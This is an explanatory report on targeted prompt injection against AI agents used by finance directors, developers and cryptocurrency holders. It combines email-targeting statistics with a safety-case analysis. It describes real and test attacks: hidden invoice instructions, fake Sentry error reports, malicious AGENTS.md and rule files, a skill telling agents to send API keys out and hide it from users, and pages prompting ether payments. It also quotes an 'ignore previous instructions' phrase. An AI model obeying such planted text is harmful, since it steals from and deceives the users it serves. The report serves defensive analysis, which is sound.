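# Targeted Prompt Injection Against High-Privilege and High-Value Users of AI Agents

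## What is targeted prompt injection, and what must a safety case for an AI agent show?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on an AI model. A third party hides instructions in something the software will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model acts on them against the user's interests. The attack is targeted if the third party prepares it for a chosen person, role or organisation.

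An AI agent is an AI model that reads outside content and takes actions with a user's accounts and tools. According to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, such a system consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. It may run with little or no human oversight. For example, when a user asks an email agent to deal with the morning's messages, it opens them, looks things up in older mail and the calendar, and sends replies.

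Some researchers also use "prompt injection" for a user's own attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The kind that threatens users is indirect prompt injection, in which the misleading text comes from someone who is neither the user nor the AI (OpenAI, *Understanding prompt injections*, 2025).

### Why planted text can steer an agent

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds the text of each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as one piece of text, and may follow either.

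Databases once had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so the database can never run the input. Language models have no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a sequence, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

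Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, turn this into a formal argument. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the incoming email all enter the model through a single stream. The labels meant to separate them are also tokens, which an attacker can type. Any rule the model learns for telling commands from data must therefore rely on the content of the text, part of which the attacker writes. They conclude that for every such rule, some text has a nonzero chance of getting past it.

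The proof is only a sketch, and "above zero" is a weak claim. It doesn't establish how hard the text is to find or how often it works, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can lower success rates. But their result means that the model's training alone cannot guarantee that the chance is zero. How small the chance must be depends on what an attacker could do after succeeding.

The planted text has also become more persuasive. Early attacks were blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a later attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, using an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. The email told the reader's assistant that it had full authorisation to collect an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. In testing against ChatGPT, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked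 it to research the day's emails for anything about a new employee process. That request matched the subject of the email. An attacker who knows what a person is likely to ask of an agent can arrange such a match, which is one reason to expect preparation to make attacks more successful.

An attacker needs a way to get text to the model and a capability that becomes dangerous once the model is misled. OpenAI's engineers call these the source and the sink. Bhattarai and Vu list three conditions: untrusted input, access to private data and the power to act on the outside world. An email agent meets all three by design. David C advises designers to treat the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and to measure an attack's impact by the worst the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, two people using the same model can face very different dangers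 if their agents have different tools.

### Targeted attacks, privilege and value

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is older than AI agents. In an untargeted attack, such as mass phishing, the attacker goes after as many devices, services or users as possible and does not care who the victims are, according to NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016). In a targeted attack, the attacker singles out an organisation, may spend months preparing, and often does more damage because the attack is tailored to the victim's systems and staff. The standard example is spear-phishing, in which the attacker sends a deceptive email to selected individuals.

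Both kinds also apply to agents. An instruction in a comment under a hotel listing is untargeted because it is aimed at any agent that reads the page. An email to one named finance director that mentions her suppliers and suits the way she uses her agent is targeted. Attacks on a role, such as one message to everyone with the job title "financial controller", fall between these two. They count as targeted even if the attacker knows nothing else about the recipients. A targeted attack is not necessarily sophisticated, since NCSC observes that attackers generally try cheap, widely available tools first. A user's exposure therefore has two parts, which are how many attacks reach the user's agent in a given time and how well prepared those attacks are.

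Attackers may target a person for their privileges or their value. A high-privilege user has accounts that can do things that affect others, such as changing shared code or approving payments. A high-value user is someone whose compromise would benefit the attacker greatly, whatever their formal privileges. Users are often both, but not always. An executive's assistant may have little money but be able to read the executive's mail and send messages in the executive's name. A private holder of cryptocurrency has no authority over anyone, but a single transfer could empty their wallet.

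*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, similarly divides attackers' goals. It treats using an agent's privileges to do what the attacker cannot do directly as mostly an "enabler", a step towards another goal, and treats fraud and data theft as "outcomes". Attackers therefore often steal privilege to reach something valuable that belongs to someone else. High-privilege and high-value users also differ in who bears the loss. A cryptocurrency holder who connects an agent to his wallet mostly risks his own money, whereas a developer who connects one to a shared code repository exposes everyone who runs the code.

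### One invoice, two inboxes

Suppose a company gives all its staff the same email agent. An intern in marketing and the finance director receive the same message. It contains an ordinary-looking supplier's invoice and, in white text on a white background, three instructions for any AI agent that reads it. Both users ask their agents to deal with the new mail, and the message deceives the model in both cases.

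Criminals already send such messages. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another security company, Sublime Security, observed on October 22, 2026. The attackers sent fake invoices for around $88,000, with invisible instructions for email agents, mostly to financial controllers.

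The effect of a successful injection depends on which accounts the agent can access. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an email assistant operates with the same access and privileges as its user.

| Hidden instruction | The intern's agent | The finance director's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice into a new bank account | Has no payment tool, so nothing happens | Can approve payments, so the money leaves |
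| Forward recent messages about pay and banking to an outside address | Finds the intern's own payslip and a few internal contacts | Finds payroll files, bank correspondence and unpublished accounts |
| Archive the email | Hides an attack that achieved little | Delays discovery of the theft |

An attacker can still gain something from the intern's agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include among an attacker's possible goals sending an email from the victim that asks a co-worker to approve a security-sensitive action. The intern's agent can send such an email to the finance director from a genuine internal address. A company that protected only its finance director would therefore miss the part of the danger that comes through the accounts of users who are less attractive targets.

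The same action by an agent can also do more harm when the user holds a more senior position. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports an internal test on the company's browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used the finding to harden the agent. If the user were an intern, a conversation would probably put things right, but a false resignation by the finance director of a listed company could reach the board, the banks and the press before anyone corrected it.

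Safeguards outside the model do not remove the difference either. A deterministic restriction is a limit that ordinary software enforces, and it holds even if the model is deceived. Software that blocks every action the user has no right to take fully protects the intern against the first instruction, but it does not protect the director, because she has the right to pay suppliers. Bhattarai and Vu say that their own architecture stops forbidden actions but not harmful uses of permitted ones. To protect the director, the company has to deny her agent something she may do herself, such as paying an account for the first time. David C cites a stricter rule, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's invoice could then make no payments at all, which would hinder the director's work every day but would not affect the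 intern's.

### Risk and the safety case

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, take this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. For prompt injection the harm is a successful attack, and the simplest way to combine the two parts is to multiply:

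expected loss per year = attacks per year × chance that each succeeds × loss from each success

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent obeys one such email in a hundred, whoever its user is. A success costs $1,000 through the intern's account and $88,000 through the director's. If each receives one attack a year, the expected annual losses are $10 and $880. If the director receives ten, her expected loss rises to $8,800, which is 880 times the intern's. A laboratory test would give the same 1% for both users, because it measures only the middle term. Even that term may differ in practice, because the emails that reach the director may be better prepared than those in the test.

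A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry introduced the method formally in 1965, and other hazardous industries later took it up. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts, and the company with the email agent would have to supply each of them:

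- the objective, or claim: the expected loss from prompt injection stays below a stated figure
- the argument: the model seldom obeys planted text, and outside software limits the damage when it does
- the evidence: attack tests, checks that the software limits hold, and records of incidents
- the scope: which version of the agent, with which tools, on whose accounts

The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. An attack success rate of 1% is evidence, but the developer still has to explain why 1% is low enough for the particular users and tools involved.

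Safety cases may not suit attacks. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, despite efforts to join them. Unlike an accidental fault such as a corroded valve, an attacker looks for the person whose compromise would be most valuable, so the first and last terms of the multiplication tend to rise together. This makes the developer's argument harder to make, but the developer still has to make it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise existing safety cases for AI for concentrating on the moment of deployment, when a safety case should cover a system's whole life. For example, if the intern using an email agent gets a permanent job in accounts and the right to approve payments, the old argument no longer covers him, even though the model is the same.

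There is little existing work on whose accounts the scope should cover. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case for a model open to anyone with a free online account, and set the limit of acceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A single limit makes sense for catastrophes on that scale, since it hardly matters whose account the disaster started from. With prompt injection, the user is the victim or the way to the victim, yet a single limit for "anyone with an account" would be the same for an intern and a finance director. NIST asks in its notice how the security risks of agents vary by model capability, scaffolding, tools, deployment method, hosting and use case, "and otherwise". The kind of user would have to fall under "and otherwise". *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton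 and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the wording of the top-level claim among the unsolved problems.

The company must decide for which user the claim "acceptably safe" has to hold. It could make the claim about the average employee, but the many interns would then outweigh the one director. It could make the claim about the director alone, but it might then withhold the tool from everyone even though it is safe for nearly all of them. Or it could divide its staff into groups with similar exposure and similar possible losses, and argue the case separately for each group.

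## Which people do email attackers single out, and how strongly?

Email is the best-measured precedent for attacks on agents. Criminals have sent tailored messages to chosen people since the 2000s, and companies that filter email have counted who receives them. An email agent reads the same inbox, so these counts help estimate how the number of attacks per year differs between users, but they don't measure how often an agent would obey an attacker's instructions.

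### Mass phishing

The largest study, *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020), covers ordinary consumers. It draws on 1.2 billion emails that Gmail flagged as phishing or malware between April and August 2020. Attackers targeted about 17 million users in an average week. The median targeted user received one phishing email in a week, while 10% received at least five.

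The researchers, from Stanford and Google, then compared users who received at least one attack in a given week with a random sample of users who received none. They compared the groups' odds of being attacked, meaning the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. Users whose details had leaked in a data breach had 5.2 times the odds of other users, after allowing for age, country and the other attributes in the model. Heavy Gmail users had about the same increase in odds over inactive users. Age mattered less. People aged 55 to 64 had 1.64 times the odds of those aged 18 to 24. The breach figure is only a rough average because it varied widely from week to week (standard deviation 4.43).

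People with leaked addresses and busy accounts are easy to find but not necessarily valuable to a thief. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that attackers harvest addresses from breached data. Their model did not include occupation, so it cannot show whether a finance director is targeted more than an intern. Its closest proxy for wealth was device type. The odds of being targeted were 0.80 times as high for people who used only a phone as for people who used several types of device, which may be because poorer people are more likely to own only a phone.

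The study also found that 10% of phishing campaigns, which are batches of near-identical messages, sent 76% of the phishing emails. This figure doesn't measure how concentrated the attacks were on particular people, because a large campaign can spread the risk evenly by sending one email to each of a million people.

This study misses most carefully targeted attacks. It counted an email as phishing only if it contained a link that Google had identified as dangerous, so a plain-text email asking one finance director for a payment would not be included. Anonymity rules also prevented the researchers from following anyone from one week to the next, so nobody can tell from their data whether the 10% are the same people every week, which would mean hundreds of attacks a year for each of them, or different people each time.

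### Targeted malware at work

The main source of evidence about jobs is an older study, *Are You at Risk?* (Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues, 2015), which covered targeted emails that the security company Symantec blocked, mostly in 2013. The researchers used a case-control design, a method from epidemiology that compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not, to find how they differ. They compared 4,150 employees who had received a targeted attack with 12,031 who had not, all from the same 82 organisations, and took their job titles from LinkedIn.

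The result of such a study is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (targeted people with the trait ÷ targeted people without it) ÷ (untargeted people with the trait ÷ untargeted people without it)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 targeted employees and 20 of 300 untargeted employees are assistants. The odds of being an assistant are 20 to 80 (0.25) in the targeted group and 20 to 280 (0.071) in the untargeted group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. A ratio of 1 means that assistants are equally common in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means that they are rarer among the targeted.

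Thonnard and colleagues found these ratios for job levels:

| Job level | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff | 3.46 | 2.62–4.56 |
| Managers | 2.63 | 2.35–2.94 |
| Directors | 1.79 | 1.51–2.13 |
| Temporary workers | 1.74 | 1.27–2.39 |
| Executives | 1.45 | 1.16–1.82 |
| Individual contributors | 1.29 | 1.13–1.47 |
| Interns | 0.16 | 0.03–0.84 |
| Others | 0.27 | 0.25–0.30 |

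Attackers single out support staff, a group that includes personal assistants, much more strongly than executives. The interval for support staff lies entirely above the one for executives, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Support staff also rank above managers, but that difference is less certain because the two intervals overlap. The study did not test why assistants attract attacks, but possible reasons are that they open attachments from strangers all day and can often read the executive's mail.

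Differences between departments were smaller. The ratio was 1.81 for finance and 1.61 for engineering, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the two with confidence.

These ratios have several limits. Each one compares a group with everybody else in the sample, including the "others", who seldom received attacks, which is partly why almost every named level has a ratio above 1. The researchers recorded only whether a person had received a targeted attack, so an executive who received fifty targeted emails counts the same as one who received a single email. They used only organisations with at least 100 targeted employees, which attackers were clearly pursuing already. Thonnard and colleagues warn that the results for individuals depend heavily on which LinkedIn profiles they found.

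A case-control study also cannot measure absolute risk, the chance that a particular assistant will receive an attack this year, because the researchers choose how many people go into each group. In the invented example, 20 of the 40 assistants had received an attack, which looks like a risk of 50%. If the researchers had instead collected 3,000 untargeted employees, 200 of them assistants, the odds ratio would still be 3.5, but only 20 of 220 assistants, or 9%, would have received an attack. The expected-loss calculation for an agent needs the number of attacks per year, which an odds ratio of 3.46 does not provide.

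The study's largest odds ratios are for organisations. Thonnard and colleagues compared 3,183 organisations that had received at least one targeted attack with 15,915 that had received only ordinary malware. Organisations with more than 5,000 staff had an odds ratio of 27.12, while those with up to 250 had 0.85. In the first three months of 2014, about 1 in 1.4 of the largest organisations in the sample received a targeted attack, compared with 1 in 8.2 of the smallest.

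The ratio of 27 matters to a company's security team, but it is weak evidence about the risk to any one employee. A large organisation has more inboxes, and an attack on any of them counts. Suppose every inbox in the world had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving a targeted attack in a year. A firm with 100 inboxes would have a 1% chance of at least one attack, and a firm with 5,000 would have a 39% chance. The odds ratio between them would be about 64, even though every inbox faced the same risk.

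An earlier study from the same company, *Who's Next?* (Lee, 2012), shows that attackers sometimes select people for what they know. It compared 182 people at academic institutions who received targeted malware in 2010 and 2011 with 188 who received common, untargeted malware. The odds ratio for receiving targeted malware was 11.79 for social scientists, 12.03 for specialists in the languages and literature of Asia, Africa and other regions outside Europe, and 0.25 for non-academic staff. The attackers apparently wanted economic and political information, so a lecturer in South Asian studies was a better target than a senior university administrator.

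The ratio for language specialists is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.54 to 94.16, because it corresponds to only 11 people in the targeted group and one in the other. The social science result is firmer, since it corresponds to 57 people in the targeted group and 7 in the other. Lee also reports that targeted attacks were rare. In 2011 Symantec's service detected 82 a day while blocking around 500,000 pieces of malware, or about one targeted attack for every 6,000 pieces.

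### How unevenly losses fall

Symantec's data end in early 2014 and mostly concern espionage. For someone with authority over payments, the more relevant crime is business email compromise, in which an attacker poses as a colleague, manager or supplier to obtain money or sensitive information. It is rare but expensive. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public, allows a comparison with ordinary phishing:

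| Crime in 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $215.8 million | about $1,130 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

Business email compromise made up 2.5% of all complaints and 14.6% of all losses, and its average loss was about 109 times that of phishing. These figures cover only people who complained to the FBI, and the ratio is not constant. Wassermann, Meyer and colleagues calculated in *Targeted Attacks* (2023) that phishing victims in the FBI's 2021 data lost only $136 on average.

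Averages also hide how losses vary between victims. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), businesses reported the cost of their most disruptive breach or attack of the past year. The median was £0, and three-quarters put the cost at £200 or less. The worst-hit 5% reported at least £4,000, or at least £10,000 among medium and large businesses. The survey probably misses some of the largest losses, because they are too rare for a sample of this size to capture reliably.

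Attacks cluster in a similar way. Among British businesses that suffered any cyber crime, nearly all of it phishing, the median number of crimes in the year was 3 and the mean was 19. Hardly any business suffers close to the mean number. For example, ten businesses would produce these figures if nine suffered 3 crimes each and the tenth suffered 163. The survey counts businesses rather than people, and 48% of large businesses experienced a cyber crime, against 17% of those with the fewest staff, so part of the clustering again comes from the number of inboxes.

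### Who receives business email compromise

The best evidence on recipients comes from *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019), a peer-reviewed study by researchers at Columbia University and Barracuda, a company that sells email protection. The study classified the recipient and the impersonated person in attacks on 50 randomly chosen Barracuda customers. Barracuda had already published the same results in its *Threat Spotlight* in 2018, so they are dated too.

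As an illustration, the last column of the table divides 1,000 attacks among the 100 staff of an invented firm: one chief executive, one chief financial officer, three other chief officers, ten people in finance and human resources, and 85 others.

| Role | Share of attacks received | Share of attacks that impersonate the role | Attacks per person in the invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 2.2% | 42.9% | 22 |
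| Chief financial officer | 16.9% | 2.2% | 169 |
| Other chief officers | 10.2% | 4.5% | 34 |
| Finance and human resources | 16.9% | 2.2% | 17 |
| Everyone else | 53.7% | 48.1% | 6 |

More than half of the attacks went to people outside leadership, finance and human resources. Cidon and colleagues conclude that a company cannot protect itself by defending only its sensitive departments, and this is right for the company as a whole. But the attacks outside those departments are spread across many people, so each person receives relatively few. In the invented firm, the chief financial officer receives about 27 times as many attacks as an ordinary employee, and the gap would be wider in a bigger firm.

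Attackers impersonate chief executives more than anyone else but seldom write to them. Assuming each company has one chief executive and one chief financial officer, the chief financial officer receives nearly eight times as many attacks as the chief executive. This makes sense because a request for an urgent transfer is most convincing when it seems to come from the chief executive and goes to someone who can make the transfer.

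The study covers only outsiders who posed as employees. It leaves out those who posed as suppliers, whose fake invoices presumably go mainly to the staff who pay invoices, so it may understate the share of attack emails that finance staff receive.

Chief executives feature more prominently in a later count by the same company. VentureBeat's *Phishers targeting everyone from sales staff to C-suite execs* (2021) reports that Barracuda analysed over 12 million attacks on more than 3 million mailboxes at about 17,000 organisations. The average chief executive received 57 phishing emails a year. The overall average was only about four attacks per mailbox, so on these figures a chief executive attracts far more than the typical employee. But IT staff, most of whom are not senior, received more than 40, and sales staff were the targets of 20% of business email compromise attacks. Barracuda found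 that 77% of business email compromise attacks targeted people outside finance and executive roles. That is higher than the 53.7% in the earlier sample, but the two figures use different job categories, so they do not establish a trend.

The most recent data come from another vendor. Abnormal AI's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026) uses a random sample of 796,505 messages from the 159 million attacks the company detected among its customers in the second half of 2025. Its appendix warns that the breakdown by job is not evidence of whom attackers prefer, because it partly reflects who the company's customers are. The data are better suited to showing which kinds of attack each job receives, and here the differences are clear:

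- Finance staff: 25.1% of the phishing they received imitated a shared document, twice the average of 12.4%.
- Sales staff: 40.5% of the supplier-fraud campaigns aimed at them used a fake request for a quote, against 15.3% overall.
- Executives: over 41% of the business email compromise they received from supposed colleagues impersonated another senior person, against 8.4% overall.

Attackers also put in more work when a request is likely to meet resistance. In fake-invoice campaigns, fewer than 1% of messages came from a supplier's real, hijacked account. The share was 26.5% when the attacker asked the company to change a supplier's bank details, a request most finance departments would check. Two users who receive the same number of attacks may therefore face attacks of very different quality.

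Abnormal AI suggests that the most exposed mailboxes may be shared ones, such as an accounts-payable address, rather than those of executives. Many people use such a mailbox, none of them knows all the suppliers, and it routinely receives payment requests. This argument is plausible, but the company did not publish a count of attacks per mailbox that would confirm it.

### How well does seniority predict targeting?

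Published figures disagree about how often attackers target an organisation's most senior people. One reason is that researchers and companies define "spear-phishing" and "business email compromise" differently, as Wassermann and colleagues found in their review of the literature. Among the sources they reviewed, the security company GreatHorn reported that finance departments received 57% of attacks and chief executives 22%, which is ten times the chief executives' share in Cidon and colleagues' sample. Nearly all the recipients in the Cosmic Lynx fraud campaign were senior executives. Some attackers clearly select targets by rank, and a study's average depends on how many of those attackers it includes.

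Other attackers hardly select their targets at all, even when they could. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale (2019)* examined attackers who sent phishing emails from hijacked employee accounts. They could have used the accounts to look for colleagues who handle payments, but most wrote to large numbers of arbitrary recipients or to much of the organisation. Only 28.6% specifically targeted many of the account's recent contacts.

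Attackers target some people more than others, but seniority is a poor predictor of whom they target. Rank matters somewhat, since executives had an odds ratio above 1 and chief executives received more phishing than IT staff. But assistants had a higher odds ratio than the executives they work for, and chief financial officers received far more fraudulent requests than chief executives. A person's function is a better guide: whether they can make payments, whether they have to open messages from strangers, and what systems or information they can reach. It is still a rough guide, because attackers pick different people depending on whether they want money, access or secrets.

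It is also uncertain how far the people who receive the most attacks are the ones who lose the most. The studies of recipients did not record losses, and the FBI reports losses by victims' age and state but not by occupation. Linking the two requires an assumption, such as that a successful fraudulent request to a chief financial officer costs more than one to a salesperson. That is very likely true, but none of these datasets measures the difference.

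## Are prompt injection attackers already singling out such users?

The email studies count attacks on people. Prompt injection attackers can also choose people by job or wealth, or they can choose a kind of agent and put instructions where it will read them. Most of the evidence so far concerns the second approach. Criminals have planted instructions for coding agents in files and on web pages. In one campaign, though, they sent hidden instructions mostly to people with a particular job. Researchers have demonstrated more precise attacks.

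### Two routes to a chosen kind of user

An attacker can send the text directly to the person. Anyone who knows a finance director's address can email her, invite her to a meeting or share a document with her, and her agent will read the text because it is in her inbox, calendar or files. Because the attacker knows who will receive the text, they can adapt it to her suppliers and habits. But each message reaches only one person, a mail filter may block it, and the attacker has to find her address and preferably learn something about her work.

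The attacker can also plant the text in places that such people's agents visit, such as a code repository, an issue tracker (a list of reported faults), the web page of a software package or a finance site. The attacker doesn't need to know who these people are, because each place attracts a particular kind of user. For example, nearly everyone whose agent reads the documentation of a Python library is writing software in Python. The attacker often knows what the agent will be doing there, too. An agent that opens an error report is probably about to fix the error, so an instruction disguised as a fix suits the task.

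One planted text can also reach many more agents than one email. A single malicious page can affect many users and systems, according to *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can still target one organisation by planting text in a place that belongs to it. Usually only a company's own developers read its error tracker, and a proposed change to its code may have a single reviewer.

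### Developers

Coding agents have unusually broad powers because their work requires them. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that editors such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot can run commands on the developer's computer, potentially with the same privileges as the editor. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, a single successful attack can expose keys to cloud services, access tokens for GitHub (a site where developers keep shared code) and the addresses of private repositories. The attacker may then be able to reach the automated systems that build and release the company's software.

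Liu and colleagues tested attacks that tamper with rule files, which are lists of coding-style instructions that developers often download and that the agent treats as guidance. They took rule files from a popular public collection, paired each with a matching open-source project, and added an instruction to run a malicious command, presented as a debugging step. In one trial, Cursor searched the project for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and tried to send them to an outside server. The researchers wrote 314 such instructions, and the agents ran the malicious commands in 41% to 84% of test scenarios, depending on the set-up.

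The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers let the agents run commands without asking for approval, which they consider common practice, and removed words such as "exfiltration" that might have alerted the model. The models also date from 2025. A rule file is a fairly crude way to choose victims, since it reaches whoever downloads it. But rule files are usually specific to a programming language or type of project, so an attacker could use one to reach, say, people who write payment software.

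An attack that the company Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026 allows a more deliberate choice. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes how it works:

1. The attacker visits the website of a company that uses Sentry, a tool for collecting reports of software errors. The site's code contains a public key that lets anyone submit a report.
2. Using that key, the attacker submits a fake error report. It includes a command, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
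3. A developer at the company asks a coding agent to fix the open errors.
4. The agent reads the fake report and runs the command with the developer's privileges.

The attacker can therefore pick a company but not a person, because the command runs on the computer of whichever developer asks first. Tenet found usable keys at 2,388 organisations. The Next Web reports that these organisations ranged from a company worth $250 billion to developers working alone. An attacker could also submit the same report to thousands of projects at once, without choosing a company.

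Tenet reports an 85% success rate against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster writes that Tenet confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real-world targets, while The Next Web describes the 85% as the result of controlled tests, so it is unclear exactly what the percentage counts. It covers attacks by researchers, not criminals. The agents ran the command even when their instructions warned them to ignore untrusted data. Sentry added a filter for one specific piece of attack text but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible".

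A flaw in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, comes closer to letting attackers target a particular person. Developers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which their colleagues review. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how an attacker can hide text in a pull request, and how the reviewer's agent then acts on that text with the reviewer's permissions. Reviewers often have more access than the people whose work they check, so someone with a junior account could use the flaw to act with a senior colleague's permissions.

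Criminals have attacked developers' agents too. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company had caught live malware on a customer's machine. The customer's coding agent had started work in the Downloads folder, which contained an AGENTS.md file. Many coding agents look for a file with that name and treat its contents as instructions. Claude Code has done so since September 2026 if it finds no instruction file of its own, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

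The AGENTS.md file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but a step near the end presented installing a malicious package as routine preparation. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder at some point. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but it also has records from customers' machines that few others can see.

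Nobody knows how the file reached the customer. Forever showed that a web page can save a file with a chosen name and contents to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. The attacker may have planted it on the computer of everyone who visited some page, or may have targeted this company specifically. The case is good evidence that criminals target coding agents, but it doesn't show that they single out particular developers.

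Other malicious files have turned up at VirusTotal, a Google service where people submit suspicious files. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) describe a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for an agent, that directs the agent to send API keys to an outside address under the pretext of maintenance and not to mention this to the user. It stayed active for nearly two months without being detected. Since the start of 2026, they have seen a steady increase in skill files with risky or malicious instructions, though they note that not all were necessarily harmful.

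They also found a file in a fake coding challenge that makes a developer's editor download and run hidden code. The attack resembles campaigns that researchers frequently attribute to North Korean attackers, who lure IT professionals with technical challenges. The file uses the editor's automatic task settings and doesn't need to deceive a model, so it is not clearly prompt injection. But it shows that attackers who already seek out developers are placing malicious files in the folders that AI coding tools use, and they would not have to change much to address the agent instead.

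How far a company can reverse such an attack depends on what the attacker took and how soon someone notices. The company can cancel stolen keys quickly, but it cannot get back source code the attacker has copied. If the attacker altered published software, the company can withdraw the altered version, but some customers may already have run it.

### Cryptocurrency holders

An agent connected to a cryptocurrency wallet can send money, and its owner can recover a confirmed transfer only if the recipient agrees to return it. The possible loss is therefore whatever the agent can spend before its owner notices.

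*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns. In one, the attackers built a website that imitates the documentation of a Python library and filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. Hidden text on the page presents a $3 licence key as the solution to an error and directs the agent to pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a successful transfer, the page displays a fake key. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, notes that the campaigns catch people as well as agents. The visible part of the page offers human readers the same ways to pay.

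This campaign targets coding agents that can make payments, whoever owns them. Each success earns the attackers $3 whether the victim is rich or poor, so they seem to rely on many payments too small for anyone to check. They also have ten GitHub repositories that link to similar sites. Judging by the names, the baits include tools for tracking sneaker releases, booking restaurants, applying for visas and trading digital assets. Only two of the ten seem meant for people who trade or invest.

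Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models. The agent paid when running on four of them, two of Meta's Llama models from 2024 and two of Google's Gemini models from 2025. This shows that the page can work on an agent with unrestricted access to money. Four in 26 is not the attack's success rate, because it counts models rather than attempts and most people's agents don't run on a model picked at random from the list.

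The other campaign selects more clearly for people who own cryptocurrency. The attackers imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. Hidden text on their site tells AI models to treat it as the official one and to rank it first for searches such as DeBank's login page or wallet download. Few people without cryptocurrency make those searches. The agent recommends the site to its user but moves no money itself, and the user presumably then faces ordinary phishing.

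When Zscaler supplied the real DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A user whose agent already had the correct address would therefore have been safe in these tests.

Zscaler's report identifies no user whose agent paid. The attackers' wallet has received payments, but they were larger than the page requests, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Unit 42 has also found live pages that try to make agents start unauthorised transactions or send users to fraudulent payment links, so more than one group of criminals has had the idea. Neither of the campaigns Zscaler describes directs an agent to empty a wallet, which would be the obvious attack on someone with large holdings.

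The method of payment affects whether the victim can recover the loss. Someone whose agent pays the $3 by card can dispute the charge with the bank, but someone whose agent sends ether usually has no remedy.

### Finance staff and executives

AI agents used by finance staff and executives work mainly with email, calendars and company documents. An attacker can reach these agents by sending a message, and most organisations publish or reuse address formats that make senior staff's addresses easy to guess. An assistant that only summarises documents can leak them, and one with payment tools can also lose the organisation money.

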